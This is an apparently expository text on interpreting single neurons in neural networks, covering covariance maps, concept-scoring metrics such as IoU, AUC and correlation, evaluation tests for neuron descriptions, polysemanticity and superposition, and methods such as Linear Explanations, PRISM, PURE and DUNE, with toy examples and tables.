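Channel 91 in AlphaZero's first block is a practical example. Its map shows a diagonal mover on d5 and a rook or queen on e3, but not whether the neuron needs both or responds to either. Comparing its average activation in positions with only one of them, only the other, both and neither would answer this. (A neuron that responds to two unrelated concepts also produces a mixed map.)

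Looking at one neighbourhood of inputs at a time can be more practical when there are many possible combinations. PatternLocal, a method from Gjølbye and colleagues, finds a linear function that approximates the model near one input, then computes the covariance of that function with each input feature, giving nearby data more weight.

Gjølbye and colleagues give an example with three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where s₁, s₂ and d are independent and Gaussian. The classifier's answer depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. Over the whole dataset, the product s₁s₂ has zero covariance with all three inputs. But near a point where s₂ is positive, the product rises with s₁, so a local map can detect the relationship. They calculate that PatternLocal assigns no importance to the suppressor x₃, while three standard methods assign it substantial importance.

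Their calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, so it holds only for a wide neighbourhood. In a small round neighbourhood the inputs are almost uncorrelated, and the local covariances approach the local weights, including the one on x₃. For example, let s₁, s₂ and d each have variance 1, and consider a point where s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1. If the data weights are Gaussian with standard deviation 0.3, x₃ gets about three quarters as much importance as x₁. The width of the neighbourhood therefore affects what the map measures.

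A global map needs no such choice, but the researcher should measure how much of the neuron's behaviour it leaves out. This can be done by predicting the activation from the input features with linear regression, adding a penalty if the features are closely related, and calculating r² on held-out data. r² is 1 for neuron 1 of the toy layer and 0 for the neuron that outputs x². A low r² means that most of the neuron's behaviour depends on combinations of features or symmetric responses, even if its map looks clear.

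## Scoring a neuron against named concepts

A covariance map shows which pixels or pieces tend to accompany a neuron's high activations, but people often want a shorter answer, such as "this neuron detects snow". To get one, researchers use a list of concepts and a dataset that records which inputs contain each concept. They compare the neuron's activations with the labels for every concept and name the neuron after the best match. This procedure scores one neuron at a time, unlike a probe, which can combine all the neurons in a layer.

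Network Dissection, one of the first automated versions, works on image networks. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes a form of it in which a second network marks where each concept appears in an image. The researchers count a channel as active wherever its activation is in its top 1 per cent, then measure how well the active areas match the marked ones. In a network that classifies scenes, one channel matched snow. Setting that channel to zero reduced the network's accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 per cent, so the network seems to use it roughly as a snow detector.

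### Four scores for one neuron

Network Dissection measures the overlap between a neuron and a concept by *intersection over union* (IoU). The researcher picks a threshold and counts the neuron as active at or above it. IoU is the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and contain the concept, divided by the number that do either or both. It is 1 when the neuron is active on exactly the inputs labelled with the concept.

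Correlation needs no threshold because it compares the raw activations with the labels, which are 1 for inputs that contain the concept and 0 for the rest.

AxBench measures detection by the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC), the chance that an input with the concept scores higher than one without it, with ties counted as half.

The fourth score is the correlation between real activations and those that a language model predicts from a written description. Cunningham and colleagues used it to compare autoencoders with ICA. If the model predicts 1 when the described concept is present and 0 when it is absent, the score equals the correlation between the real activations and the concept's labels.

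Neuron 1 of the toy layer computes 2A + B. The table gives its scores and the difference between its average activation with the concept and without it.

| Score | A | B | A or B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU, threshold 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| IoU, threshold 2 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| IoU, threshold 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Correlation | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
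| AUC | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Difference in averages | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

At a threshold of 2, the neuron looks like a perfect detector for A. Its overlap with B is only 0.05, which comes entirely from inputs that contain both features. At a threshold of 1, A and B each score 0.53, and "A or B" matches perfectly. At a threshold of 3, "A and B" matches perfectly. Network Dissection's rule of taking the top 1 per cent would select the threshold of 3, because A and B occur together in exactly 1 per cent of observations.

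Correlation uses every activation, but its scores for "A or B" and A differ by only 0.03. AUC gives three different concepts a perfect score. Its score of 0.91 for B also overstates how well the neuron detects B, since only a tenth of the inputs with an activation of 2 or more contain B.

The concept that neuron 1 is said to detect therefore depends partly on the threshold and the score. A researcher can avoid much of this dependence by tabulating how often each concept occurs at each activation level. In the toy layer, every input with an activation of 1 contains B but not A, and every input with an activation of 2 contains A but not B.

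A high threshold can be appropriate. *SuperActivators* (Goldberg, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that only a concept vector's very highest activations reliably indicate that the concept is present. If this also holds for a particular neuron, its weaker activations may be mostly noise. But the researcher has to check, because neuron 1's weaker activations are its response to B.

### Deleting labels and adding them

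*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 19 existing evaluation methods into a common form, in which each method compares a list of activations with a list of concept labels. The methods differ in the score, the source of the labels, the dataset, and whether each entry in the lists represents a whole input, a pixel or a token.

Their example is a neuron that responds to pets. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three. The table follows the Leela Chess Zero study in defining precision as the share of active inputs that fit the concept, and recall as the share of fitting inputs that are active. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two names because they treat the concept as a prediction of the neuron's activity.

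| Proposed concept | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For a neuron that fires on all pets and nothing else, the label "animal" has the same precision as "pet", and "dog" has the same recall. People who look at a neuron's strongest examples and judge whether a label fits them measure only precision, so they will accept a label that is far too broad.

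Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests. Both start with the correct concept for a neuron. The Missing Labels Test deletes a random half of the concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The Extra Labels Test doubles the number of labels by adding them to random inputs, which makes the concept too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and counted a fall only if it exceeded 0.001. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90 per cent of neurons in each test, both on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

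| Result | Scores |
|---|---|
| Passed both tests | correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1, area under the precision–recall curve |
| Failed when labels were missing | recall, AUC as defined above, difference in averages, one form of balanced accuracy |
| Failed when labels were added | precision, AUC with the neuron and the concept swapped, the other form of balanced accuracy, correlation on top-and-random samples |
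| Failed both tests | accuracy, rank correlation |
| Inconclusive | two less common scores |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it always ranks concepts in the same order as IoU.

Most failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron perfectly detects something found in 1 input in 1,000. Deleting half the labels lowers its IoU from 1 to 0.5 and its correlation from 1 to 0.71. Its AUC drops only to 0.99975, because nearly all the inputs without a label still have lower activations than those with one. Accuracy has the same weakness, since the remaining labels still match the neuron on 99.95 per cent of the dataset.

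In *top-and-random sampling*, researchers save money by taking half of their test inputs from the neuron's strongest examples and the other half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each. This method can fail to detect that a description is too broad. If a concept occurs in 0.2 per cent of inputs and a description covers twice that many, the 25 random inputs will usually contain none of the extra ones, so the description gets the same score as the correct one. The problem affects a good deal of work on language models, including the rank correlations in Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder study. A uniform sample doesn't have this bias, but it has to be much larger.

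The difference in averages helps when comparing rare chess pieces with common ones in a covariance map, but it is a poor way to choose a name for a neuron. For neuron 1, it gives "A and B" a higher score than A, because the few inputs with both features have the highest activations.

Labels from image generators cause a related problem. Some researchers generate pictures from a concept's name, count those as the positive examples, and treat all the pictures in an ordinary dataset as negatives. Some of those negatives will contain the concept, so the labels are incomplete. Scores that hardly change when labels are missing suit this setup, but they also can't detect a description that is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated images for one half of the evaluation and real images for the other, or relabelling all the images with a separate model.

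Passing the tests is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, but it changes if all of the neuron's activations shift by a constant. Its value for neuron 1 and A is 0.90, and adding 10 to every activation would lower it to 0.37, though the neuron would distinguish the same inputs as before. Correlation would stay at 0.89. IoU also passes, but in the toy layer it gives a perfect score to three different concepts at three thresholds. The tests start by assuming that a concept is right, so they can't help a researcher choose a threshold.

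Real mistakes may add related pictures rather than random ones. For example, someone who calls a dog neuron an animal neuron has added cats and bears. Oikarinen and colleagues also ran the test with real broader categories in place of random extra labels and got nearly identical results.

### Neurons whose concept is known

The final layer of an image classifier has one neuron per class, so the correct name for each neuron is known in advance. Oikarinen and colleagues used such neurons to test which scores identify the right name. With each score, they rated every pairing of a neuron with a concept and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored higher than the incorrect ones. On their scale, 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.

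Correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), the area under the precision–recall curve (0.84) and IoU (0.81). AUC scored 0.76, the difference in averages 0.70 and precision 0.67. Changing only the inputs, to top-and-random samples, lowered correlation's score by a quarter, to 0.66.

Oikarinen and colleagues set aside 5 per cent of the neurons, whose correct concepts they knew, to find the best IoU threshold for each setting. This gave IoU an advantage it wouldn't have on ordinary hidden neurons, whose correct concepts are unknown. The neurons tested also suit the method, because training pushes each output neuron towards exactly one class, whereas a neuron like 2A + B has no single correct name.

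### Human ratings across the whole range

Correlation needs a label for every input, which can be expensive. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, and paying three people to check each one for a single concept would cost about $600. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the correlation from 180 photographs per neuron.

Choosing those photographs uniformly would not work for most concepts. If a concept appears in 1 photograph in 1,000, a random sample of 180 has an 84 per cent chance of containing none. The researchers therefore used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text fits an image, to guess which photographs contain the concept. They drew most of the sample from photographs that, according to this guess, contribute a lot to the correlation. They drew the remaining fifth uniformly, so that any photograph could be selected.

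The sample then contains far too many positive examples, so the calculation divides each photograph's contribution by how much more often the method selects it than uniform sampling would. A photograph that is 20 times as likely to be selected counts for a twentieth as much. The estimate still includes the weaker activations, and it needs about one-thirteenth as many photographs as uniform sampling for the same accuracy.

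The raters were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and in a trial with known answers they were wrong about 23 per cent of the time. With rare concepts, that error rate produces more false positives than true ones. If a concept has a 5 per cent chance of being in a photograph and two of three raters say it is there, a majority vote counts it as present, but Bayes' rule puts the probability at only 15 per cent. A rater is only 3.3 times as likely to say yes when the concept is there as when it isn't, and the one no vote cancels one of the two yes votes. Even three yes votes raise the probability only to 66 per cent.

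The researchers used these probabilities as the labels, which reduced the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about 3. In the main version, the starting probability for each photograph came from SigLIP instead of being the same for all. They estimated that the two changes together cut the cost of the study from about $90,000 to $2,160. The study covered 1,000 descriptions, produced by five methods for 100 neurons in each of two image networks.

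MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect use large language models to write the descriptions. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model similar to SigLIP, to pick a concept, and INVERT picks the class label with the best AUC. Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, but here it could use only one. The table shows the average correlations, first with SigLIP's starting probabilities and then with a starting probability of 5 per cent for every photograph.

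| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-50, 5% | Vision transformer, SigLIP | Vision transformer, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| INVERT | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| MAIA | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Linear Explanations ranks first in every column. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this to Linear Explanations being the only one of the five methods designed to explain the entire range of activations. The two methods that rely on language models mainly use the examples that activate the neuron most strongly, so their descriptions tend to be too specific, and their quality varies a lot between neurons.

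The size of the lead is less certain because SigLIP also supplied the labels from which Linear Explanations learned its concepts. A mistake that SigLIP makes consistently could therefore raise that method's score. When every photograph is given the same starting probability, the method's lead over CLIP-Dissect is no longer statistically significant in either network, but its lead over the other three methods still is. I am less confident in the exact order of the top methods than in the finding that elaborate language-model methods didn't beat simpler ones.

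All the scores are low. A correlation of 0.2 means that the concept accounts for about 4 per cent of the variance in the neuron's activation. Rating errors explain some of the low scores, but it is hard to say how much of the rest is due to poor descriptions. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that this kind of score mixes the quality of the description with how interpretable the unit is. A clear neuron with a bad description can get the same score as a neuron that no short description fits.

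### One neuron, several datasets

The dataset can change a neuron's apparent meaning even when the scoring is sound. In a dataset that contains A but never B, neuron 1 equals 2A, so its correlation with A is exactly 1. In one that contains B but never A, neuron 1 equals B and looks like a perfect detector for B.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe a real case of this in BERT, a language model from 2018. They took the final layer's output for each of about 625,000 sentences and read the sentences that activated a neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from each source looked like convincing evidence for a single concept, but the concept differed between sources. The top sentences from Quora asked what a song means. Those from Wikipedia described events and opened with a date, and those from novels were about characters pulling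 things out of pockets and bags.

Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that activated a neuron most, compared with 14 per cent of random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. But patterns were just as common for random directions, appearing in 82 per cent of their sets. The patterns are therefore weak evidence about whether BERT uses single neurons to represent anything in particular.

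Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along any direction will usually be neighbours and have something in common. Within one collection, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose in 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs. Some of these relationships carried over between collections, with about 7 per cent of pairs showing such a trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

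Drawing examples from several sources is the obvious precaution. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses a large, mixed collection of text to study neurons that predict a particular next word. Each neuron's strongest examples came from at least two parts of the collection, which makes a consistent pattern more believable. Scoring each source separately would be a stricter check, and for neuron 1 it would show the disagreement between the two collections.

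The list of concepts needs the same scrutiny, because the procedure returns the best fit on the list even when the right concept is missing. Network Dissection and the methods based on it traditionally take their concepts from a labelled image dataset called Broden, and they did badly in the automated comparison that selected the five methods for *Beyond Top Activations*. An earlier version of that study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), suggests that Broden lacks the concepts needed to describe these neurons, such as particular animal species.

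## Neurons that respond to several concepts

A longer list of concepts doesn't help if no single concept describes the neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To look for a shared property, they generated images that activate the neuron strongly. These contained whiskers, eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing that cats and cars have in common.

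Such neurons are easy to find in other networks. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) reports one neuron in the image classifier ResNet-50 that responds to printed letters and orcas, and another that responds to badgers and the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a 2020 study of a small language model whose neurons each responded to 3.6 recognisable patterns on average.

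Polysemantic neurons also make it harder to trace how a network computes something. As Olah and colleagues point out, if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

### Blended covariance maps

Covariances add, so if part of a neuron's activation comes from cats and the rest from cars, its covariance map is the sum of a cat map and a car map. The weight of each map depends on how common that concept is in the dataset and how strongly the neuron responds to it.

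The sum may look like neither. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for cat faces and car fronts and 0 for everything else. Cat faces and car fronts each appear in a tenth of the images, never together. The table shows three pixels, measured from a neutral grey, so 1 is bright and −1 is dark.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Car front | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Other images, on average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
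| Covariance with the neuron | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The map shows pixels 1 and 2 bright together, which happens in neither cats nor cars. Pixel 3 is bright in every cat and dark in every car, but the map is blank there because the two contributions cancel. More data would make the map more precise, but it would still be misleading.

### Different reasons for a mixed response

The features may not line up with the neurons. Each neuron in the toy layer responds to both A and B, but the layer has as many neurons as features, and a probe for either feature works perfectly. Describing the layer by the two probes instead of its neurons removes the polysemanticity. A rotation alone wouldn't be enough, because the directions of A and B aren't at right angles.

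The layer may instead be in superposition. Once the toy layer also represented D, no weighted sum of its two neurons could isolate D, so no change of basis helps. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines a layer as being in superposition if W′W has no inverse, where W is the matrix whose columns are the features' directions. For A and B, W′W has 5 on the diagonal and 4 off it, so its determinant is 9 and it has an inverse. Adding D's direction, (1, 1), gives a 3 × 3 matrix whose determinant is 0, so it has no inverse. Researchers can't use this definition to test a real network, because nobody knows its W.

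Alternatively, the neuron may respond to a single feature that people split into two concepts. Dreyer and colleagues describe a ResNet-50 neuron whose strongest images show toy windmills and dogs. It seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both the sails and the dogs' ears. Showing it plain triangles in various colours and textures would test this. Olah and colleagues were confused by some InceptionV1 neurons until they noticed that all of them respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. This pattern is useful for finding the edge of an object in front of a blurred background, but nobody would have thought to list it as a concept.

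A network sometimes joins separate cases of a familiar concept. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate groups of neurons over several layers, then combines these groups' outputs in neurons that respond to heads facing either way. Each of these later neurons has two distinct sources of input but represents a single concept, a dog head.

### Features that rarely occur together

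InceptionV1 also provides a clue about why training produces polysemantic neurons. One of its layers has a neuron that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues think this sharing saves neurons for other uses. They argue that it can't result from difficulty separating cars from dogs, since the network had already separated them. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so later layers can still distinguish between them.

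Elhage and colleagues reproduced this behaviour in very small networks. They trained one network to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then reconstruct the features, with a ReLU at the output. The solution it learned depended on how often the features were absent.

| Features absent | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| never | the two most important features, at right angles |
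| 80% of the time | the four most important features, in two opposite pairs |
| 90% of the time | all five features, arranged as a pentagon |

In an opposite pair, one feature makes a number positive and the other makes it negative. The ReLU removes the negative value when the network reads either feature, so the two interfere only when both are present. If each is present 20 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both are present 4 per cent of the time. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 makes each neighbour look present at strength 0.31. A small negative offset before the ReLU can remove this interference.

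This account predicts that features will share neurons more when they are rarer, when there are fewer neurons for the same features, and when the features are similar in importance. It also offers a reason why some neurons respond to only one feature. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. A transformer's residual stream has no such nonlinearity, so there is less reason for features to line up with its coordinates. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results generalise to real networks.

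### Dividing up the available dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turn this into a problem of allocation. They define the *capacity* of feature i, whose direction is dᵢ, as

Cᵢ = (dᵢ·dᵢ)² / (sum of (dᵢ·dⱼ)² over all features j)

The sum includes feature i itself. Capacity is 1 when a feature's direction is at right angles to all the others and 0 when the layer doesn't represent the feature. The capacities of all the features add up to at most the number of neurons.

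In the toy layer, A's capacity is 5² / (5² + 4²) = 0.61. Measuring the activations along A's own direction gives 5A + 4B, whose squared correlation with A is also 0.61. The probe for A does better because it uses a direction that cancels B. A capacity below 1 therefore means that features interfere with one another when each is read along its own direction, which can happen without the layer losing any information.

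The researchers analysed how training would divide capacity among features in a network whose neurons square their inputs. The network's task is to add up the squares of all the features, each multiplied by the feature's importance. At the best solution, a little more capacity would reduce the error by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions with others. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity beyond that would still reduce the error by more than this amount, and it gets no capacity if even the first bit would reduce the error by less.

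Kurtosis determines how much features share neurons. The table applies their formula to two neurons and three features, which are equally common and either present or absent. Two of the features have an importance of 1, and the importance of the third varies.

| How often each feature is present | Ignored if its importance is below | Gets a full dimension if above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.89 | 1.06 |
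| 10% | 0.28 | 1.56 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 1.96 |

The feature shares between the two limits. A feature present 1 per cent of the time shares over almost the whole range, while for one present 20 per cent of the time, even a small difference in importance decides whether it gets everything or nothing. The model predicts no sharing at all for features present about 21 to 79 per cent of the time, which have no excess kurtosis.

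Rotating all the directions together leaves every capacity unchanged. It also leaves this network's output unchanged, because the output is a sum of squares. The theory can therefore explain why features share dimensions, but not why a feature with a dimension to itself would line up with a single neuron. Scherlis and colleagues mention rotated features as a separate cause of polysemanticity but do not study this cause.

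### Redundancy as protection against noise

Spreading a feature over several neurons might be useful even when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) treats a layer as a channel that has to carry information despite noise. Dropout, a common training technique, adds such noise by setting random neurons to zero. A feature stored in one neuron is lost whenever dropout removes that neuron, but the network can still recover a feature spread redundantly over many.

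They calculate that after N layers with dropout rate D, a code without redundancy keeps a share (1 − D)ᴺ of its capacity, while an error-correcting code can keep 1 − D regardless of the number of layers. With 20 per cent dropout and five layers, these shares are 33 and 80 per cent. Without noise, the best code packs features as densely as possible and needs only about a tenth of a neuron per feature if each feature is absent 90 per cent of the time. This rule roughly fits the results of Elhage and colleagues.

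The theory therefore predicts polysemantic neurons in both cases, but for different reasons. With little noise, features share neurons so that fewer neurons are needed. With more noise, each feature is spread over more neurons, which protects it against the noise.

Marshall and Kirchner estimate how redundant a layer is from the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix, which PCA also computes. They fit a power law in which the nth eigenvalue is proportional to nᵅ. A steep decline, with α below −1, indicates that the activations use only a few of the available directions. In an image autoencoder, α was just below −1 in the early layers, above −1 in the middle and below −1 again at the end. More dropout generally made the decline steeper, as predicted. In the language model GPT-2 XL, α stayed above −1 throughout.

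These eigenvalues can't show whether single neurons are polysemantic, because rotating a layer's activations leaves the eigenvalues the same but can turn pure neurons into mixed ones. The toy layer has eigenvalues of 0.81 and 0.09, and so would a layer of two uncorrelated neurons with those variances. The dropout experiment supports the link between noise and redundancy, but it is much weaker evidence about which neurons share features. The fit also uses only the 10th to 50th eigenvalues, a small fraction of those in a large layer.

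Evidence from larger networks doesn't clearly favour any of these accounts. Dreyer and colleagues compared the next-to-last layers of two image classifiers, which have 512 neurons in ResNet-34 and 2,048 in ResNet-101. If polysemanticity came simply from a shortage of neurons, ResNet-34 should be more polysemantic, but it seemed less so. The smaller network may also represent fewer features, which would explain the result without contradicting the theory.

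Results for language models are also mixed. In GPT-2 XL, descriptions of single neurons predicted activations fairly well in the first layers, got worse until about two thirds of the way through the network, then improved. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) scored neurons and autoencoder features in four language models, including GPT-2 XL, and found no consistent change in polysemanticity with depth. In most of these models, descriptions worked best in the middle layer. A better test would be to train otherwise identical networks with different widths and dropout rates and count the polysemantic neurons in each.

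### Looking beyond the strongest activations

A researcher who wants to understand a particular neuron doesn't have to wait for an agreed theory. The simplest precaution is to sample its whole range of activation. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found a ResNet-50 neuron whose highest activations come from snow, skis and sleds, and whose lower ones come from dogs. Methods that used only the strongest examples missed the dogs. (The two may not be unrelated, since some dogs pull sleds.)

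An experiment tested how much the weaker activations matter by setting each ResNet-50 neuron to zero in turn and measuring how much the classifier's accuracy and error changed on every image. The table shows what share of a neuron's total effect came from the images that activated it most.

| Strongest images included | First layer | Last group of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
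| 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The tenth of the images that activate the neuron most strongly accounts for about three times its proportional share of the effect, but more than two thirds of the effect comes from the other images. This probably overstates how much information the weak activations carry. Setting a neuron to zero removes its ordinary background level as well as its response to the image, so even an image with nothing relevant in it will show some effect.

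Weak activations can also be hard to name because they may not represent a concept. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and searched for a logical formula to describe each range. The lowest ranges often got formulas such as "black or blue or grey", which fit almost every image, and the same few formulas recurred across neurons. In untrained networks, every range got formulas of this kind. The search evidently returns them by default when activations are random, so they shouldn't count as an extra meaning of the neuron.

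### A weighted sum of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng describe each neuron with a formula instead of a single name. For the snow neuron, the formula begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The formula is a linear probe in reverse, since it predicts a neuron's activation from several concepts.

In the toy layer, A alone explains 80 per cent of the variance of neuron 1, and B alone explains 20 per cent. Together they explain all of it, and regression returns the exact formula, 2A + B, so we don't have to choose a threshold or decide which concept the neuron "really" detects.

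In the automated version, SigLIP supplies the concept labels. A regression with a penalty on large weights then picks out promising concepts, and a search adds the most useful of these one at a time until another would hardly help or there are ten. This takes about four seconds per neuron.

On new images, activations predicted from the formulas for ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for the next best method, CLIP-Dissect, and 0.12 for Network Dissection. Much of the gain may come from using several concepts instead of one label. Using a larger SigLIP model to make the predictions could also favour formulas learned with SigLIP, but the advantage remained when a different kind of model made them.

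The formulas are still far from complete, since a correlation of 0.38 corresponds to only 14 per cent of the variance. In a stricter test, the researchers replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the classifier's error on each image. Always predicting the average scores 0 on this test, and a perfect prediction scores 1. The formulas scored 0.07 and the other methods at most 0.02.

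A weighted sum also can't represent a neuron that responds only when two concepts occur together, unless the list of concepts includes their product. The number of possible products grows quickly as the list gets longer.

### Clustering the inputs

Without a suitable list of concepts, a researcher can collect inputs that activate the neuron and sort them into groups. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023), O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues took the images that most strongly activated a neuron, grouped them by the activations of the whole layer, and computed a direction for each group. One neuron that responded to apples, sports and net-like patterns split into two directions that were easier to interpret. Another, which responded to many kinds of elliptical shape, stayed as a single group.

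Clusters can also separate a blended covariance map if the researcher computes the covariance over each cluster together with the inputs that don't activate the neuron. The imaginary cat-and-car neuron always outputs 1 for cats, so within the cat cluster alone it has zero covariance with every pixel. The cats and the inactive images together give covariances of 0.10, 0 and 0.10, which is the cat pattern. The cars and the inactive images give 0, 0.10 and −0.10, which is the car pattern.

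The same method separates A from B in neuron 1 of the toy layer. But inputs that contain both features form a third cluster, whose map shows A and B equally. As with k-means on a whole layer, a cluster may represent a combination of features.

Sorting any set of images into similar groups will make each group look more uniform than the whole set, even if the neuron responded to the images at random. The cluster maps will also look clearer because the images in each group have similar content. Clustering the same number of random images for comparison would show how much of the improvement comes from sorting alone.

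### Several descriptions for one neuron

Language models can describe these clusters in words. For each neuron, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* takes 1,000 passages from the top 1 per cent of activations, sorts them into five clusters with a separate text model, and uses Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe each cluster. An earlier method had classified one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's descriptions of that neuron included quantities and periods of time, personal experiences, and the words "a" and "an" before certain nouns.

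To test a description, the researchers generated new text that fitted it and calculated the neuron's AUC for distinguishing this text from ordinary text. They also tested descriptions from meaningless clusters and from other neurons. These are the results for GPT-2 XL.

| Descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| From randomly grouped passages | 0.68 | 0.54 |
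| Borrowed from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

GPT-Explain, which gives each neuron one description, scored 0.64, while the best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.85. The researchers conclude that several descriptions are more accurate than one. But the best of five attempts will usually beat a single attempt. Even the best of five borrowed descriptions scored 0.65, slightly more than GPT-Explain's genuine one. It is fairer to compare PRISM's best description with the best borrowed one (0.85 against 0.65), and its average description with GPT-Explain's (0.65 against 0.64). PRISM usually finds at least one good description, but its average description scores about the same as GPT-Explain's.

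The number of clusters is also fixed at five, so a neuron with one meaning still gets five descriptions. The method therefore measures polysemanticity by how different the descriptions are. This measure agreed well with human ratings, but the ratings covered only six neurons and came from one of the study's authors. Another problem is that the text model groups passages by their overall content, so a neuron that responds only to the word "a" could end up with separate descriptions for cooking, law and sport.

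In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) also group a neuron's activations by meaning, but they then repeatedly revise each description based on how the neuron actually responds. They report that the revised descriptions correlate much more strongly with real activations than descriptions written in one pass.

### Splitting a neuron by its incoming connections

Whole images and passages contain much that a neuron ignores, so PURE groups inputs by how they activated the neuron. For each of the 100 images that activated a neuron most strongly, Dreyer and colleagues calculated how much every neuron in the layer below contributed, by multiplying its activation by its effect on the neuron under study. They then clustered the images by these contributions, usually into two groups.

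If neuron 1 of the toy layer receives A and B from two separate neurons in the layer below, its contributions are (2, 0) when only A is present and (0, 1) when only B is. Other things in the image change the contributions only if they affect the neuron. For example, one of the neurons studied responds to vegetation on the horizon. Boats or aeroplanes in the same image affect clustering by the layer's activations but mostly don't affect clustering by contributions.

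The researchers used CLIP to judge the groups, comparing the parts of the images that mattered to the neuron. In all three ResNets they tested, PURE's groups were more clearly separated than groups based on activations. In ResNet-50, splitting neurons made a large difference for only a few hundred of the 2,048, so most may not need it. But the count depends on the standard, since the researchers described three of five randomly chosen neurons as polysemantic.

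PURE assumes that each feature has its own circuit, meaning its own set of connections from earlier neurons. The dog-head neurons in InceptionV1 are a counterexample, because they have separate circuits for heads facing left and right. PURE would probably split such a neuron, though most people would say it has one meaning. Evaluating the results with CLIP can lead to the same kind of mistake. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills that activate the triangle neuron, so the evaluation would penalise a method that correctly keeps them together.

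### Subunits that add up to the original neuron

PURE only assigns each input to a group, so it provides no new units that a researcher could change inside the network. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses similar groups to replace the neuron with several subunits, and divides its incoming weights among them. If an earlier neuron contributes much more to one group than to the others, that group's subunit gets the whole weight from that earlier neuron. Otherwise the subunits share it. The subunits' weights always add up to the original ones, so their outputs add up exactly to the neuron's value before the nonlinearity.

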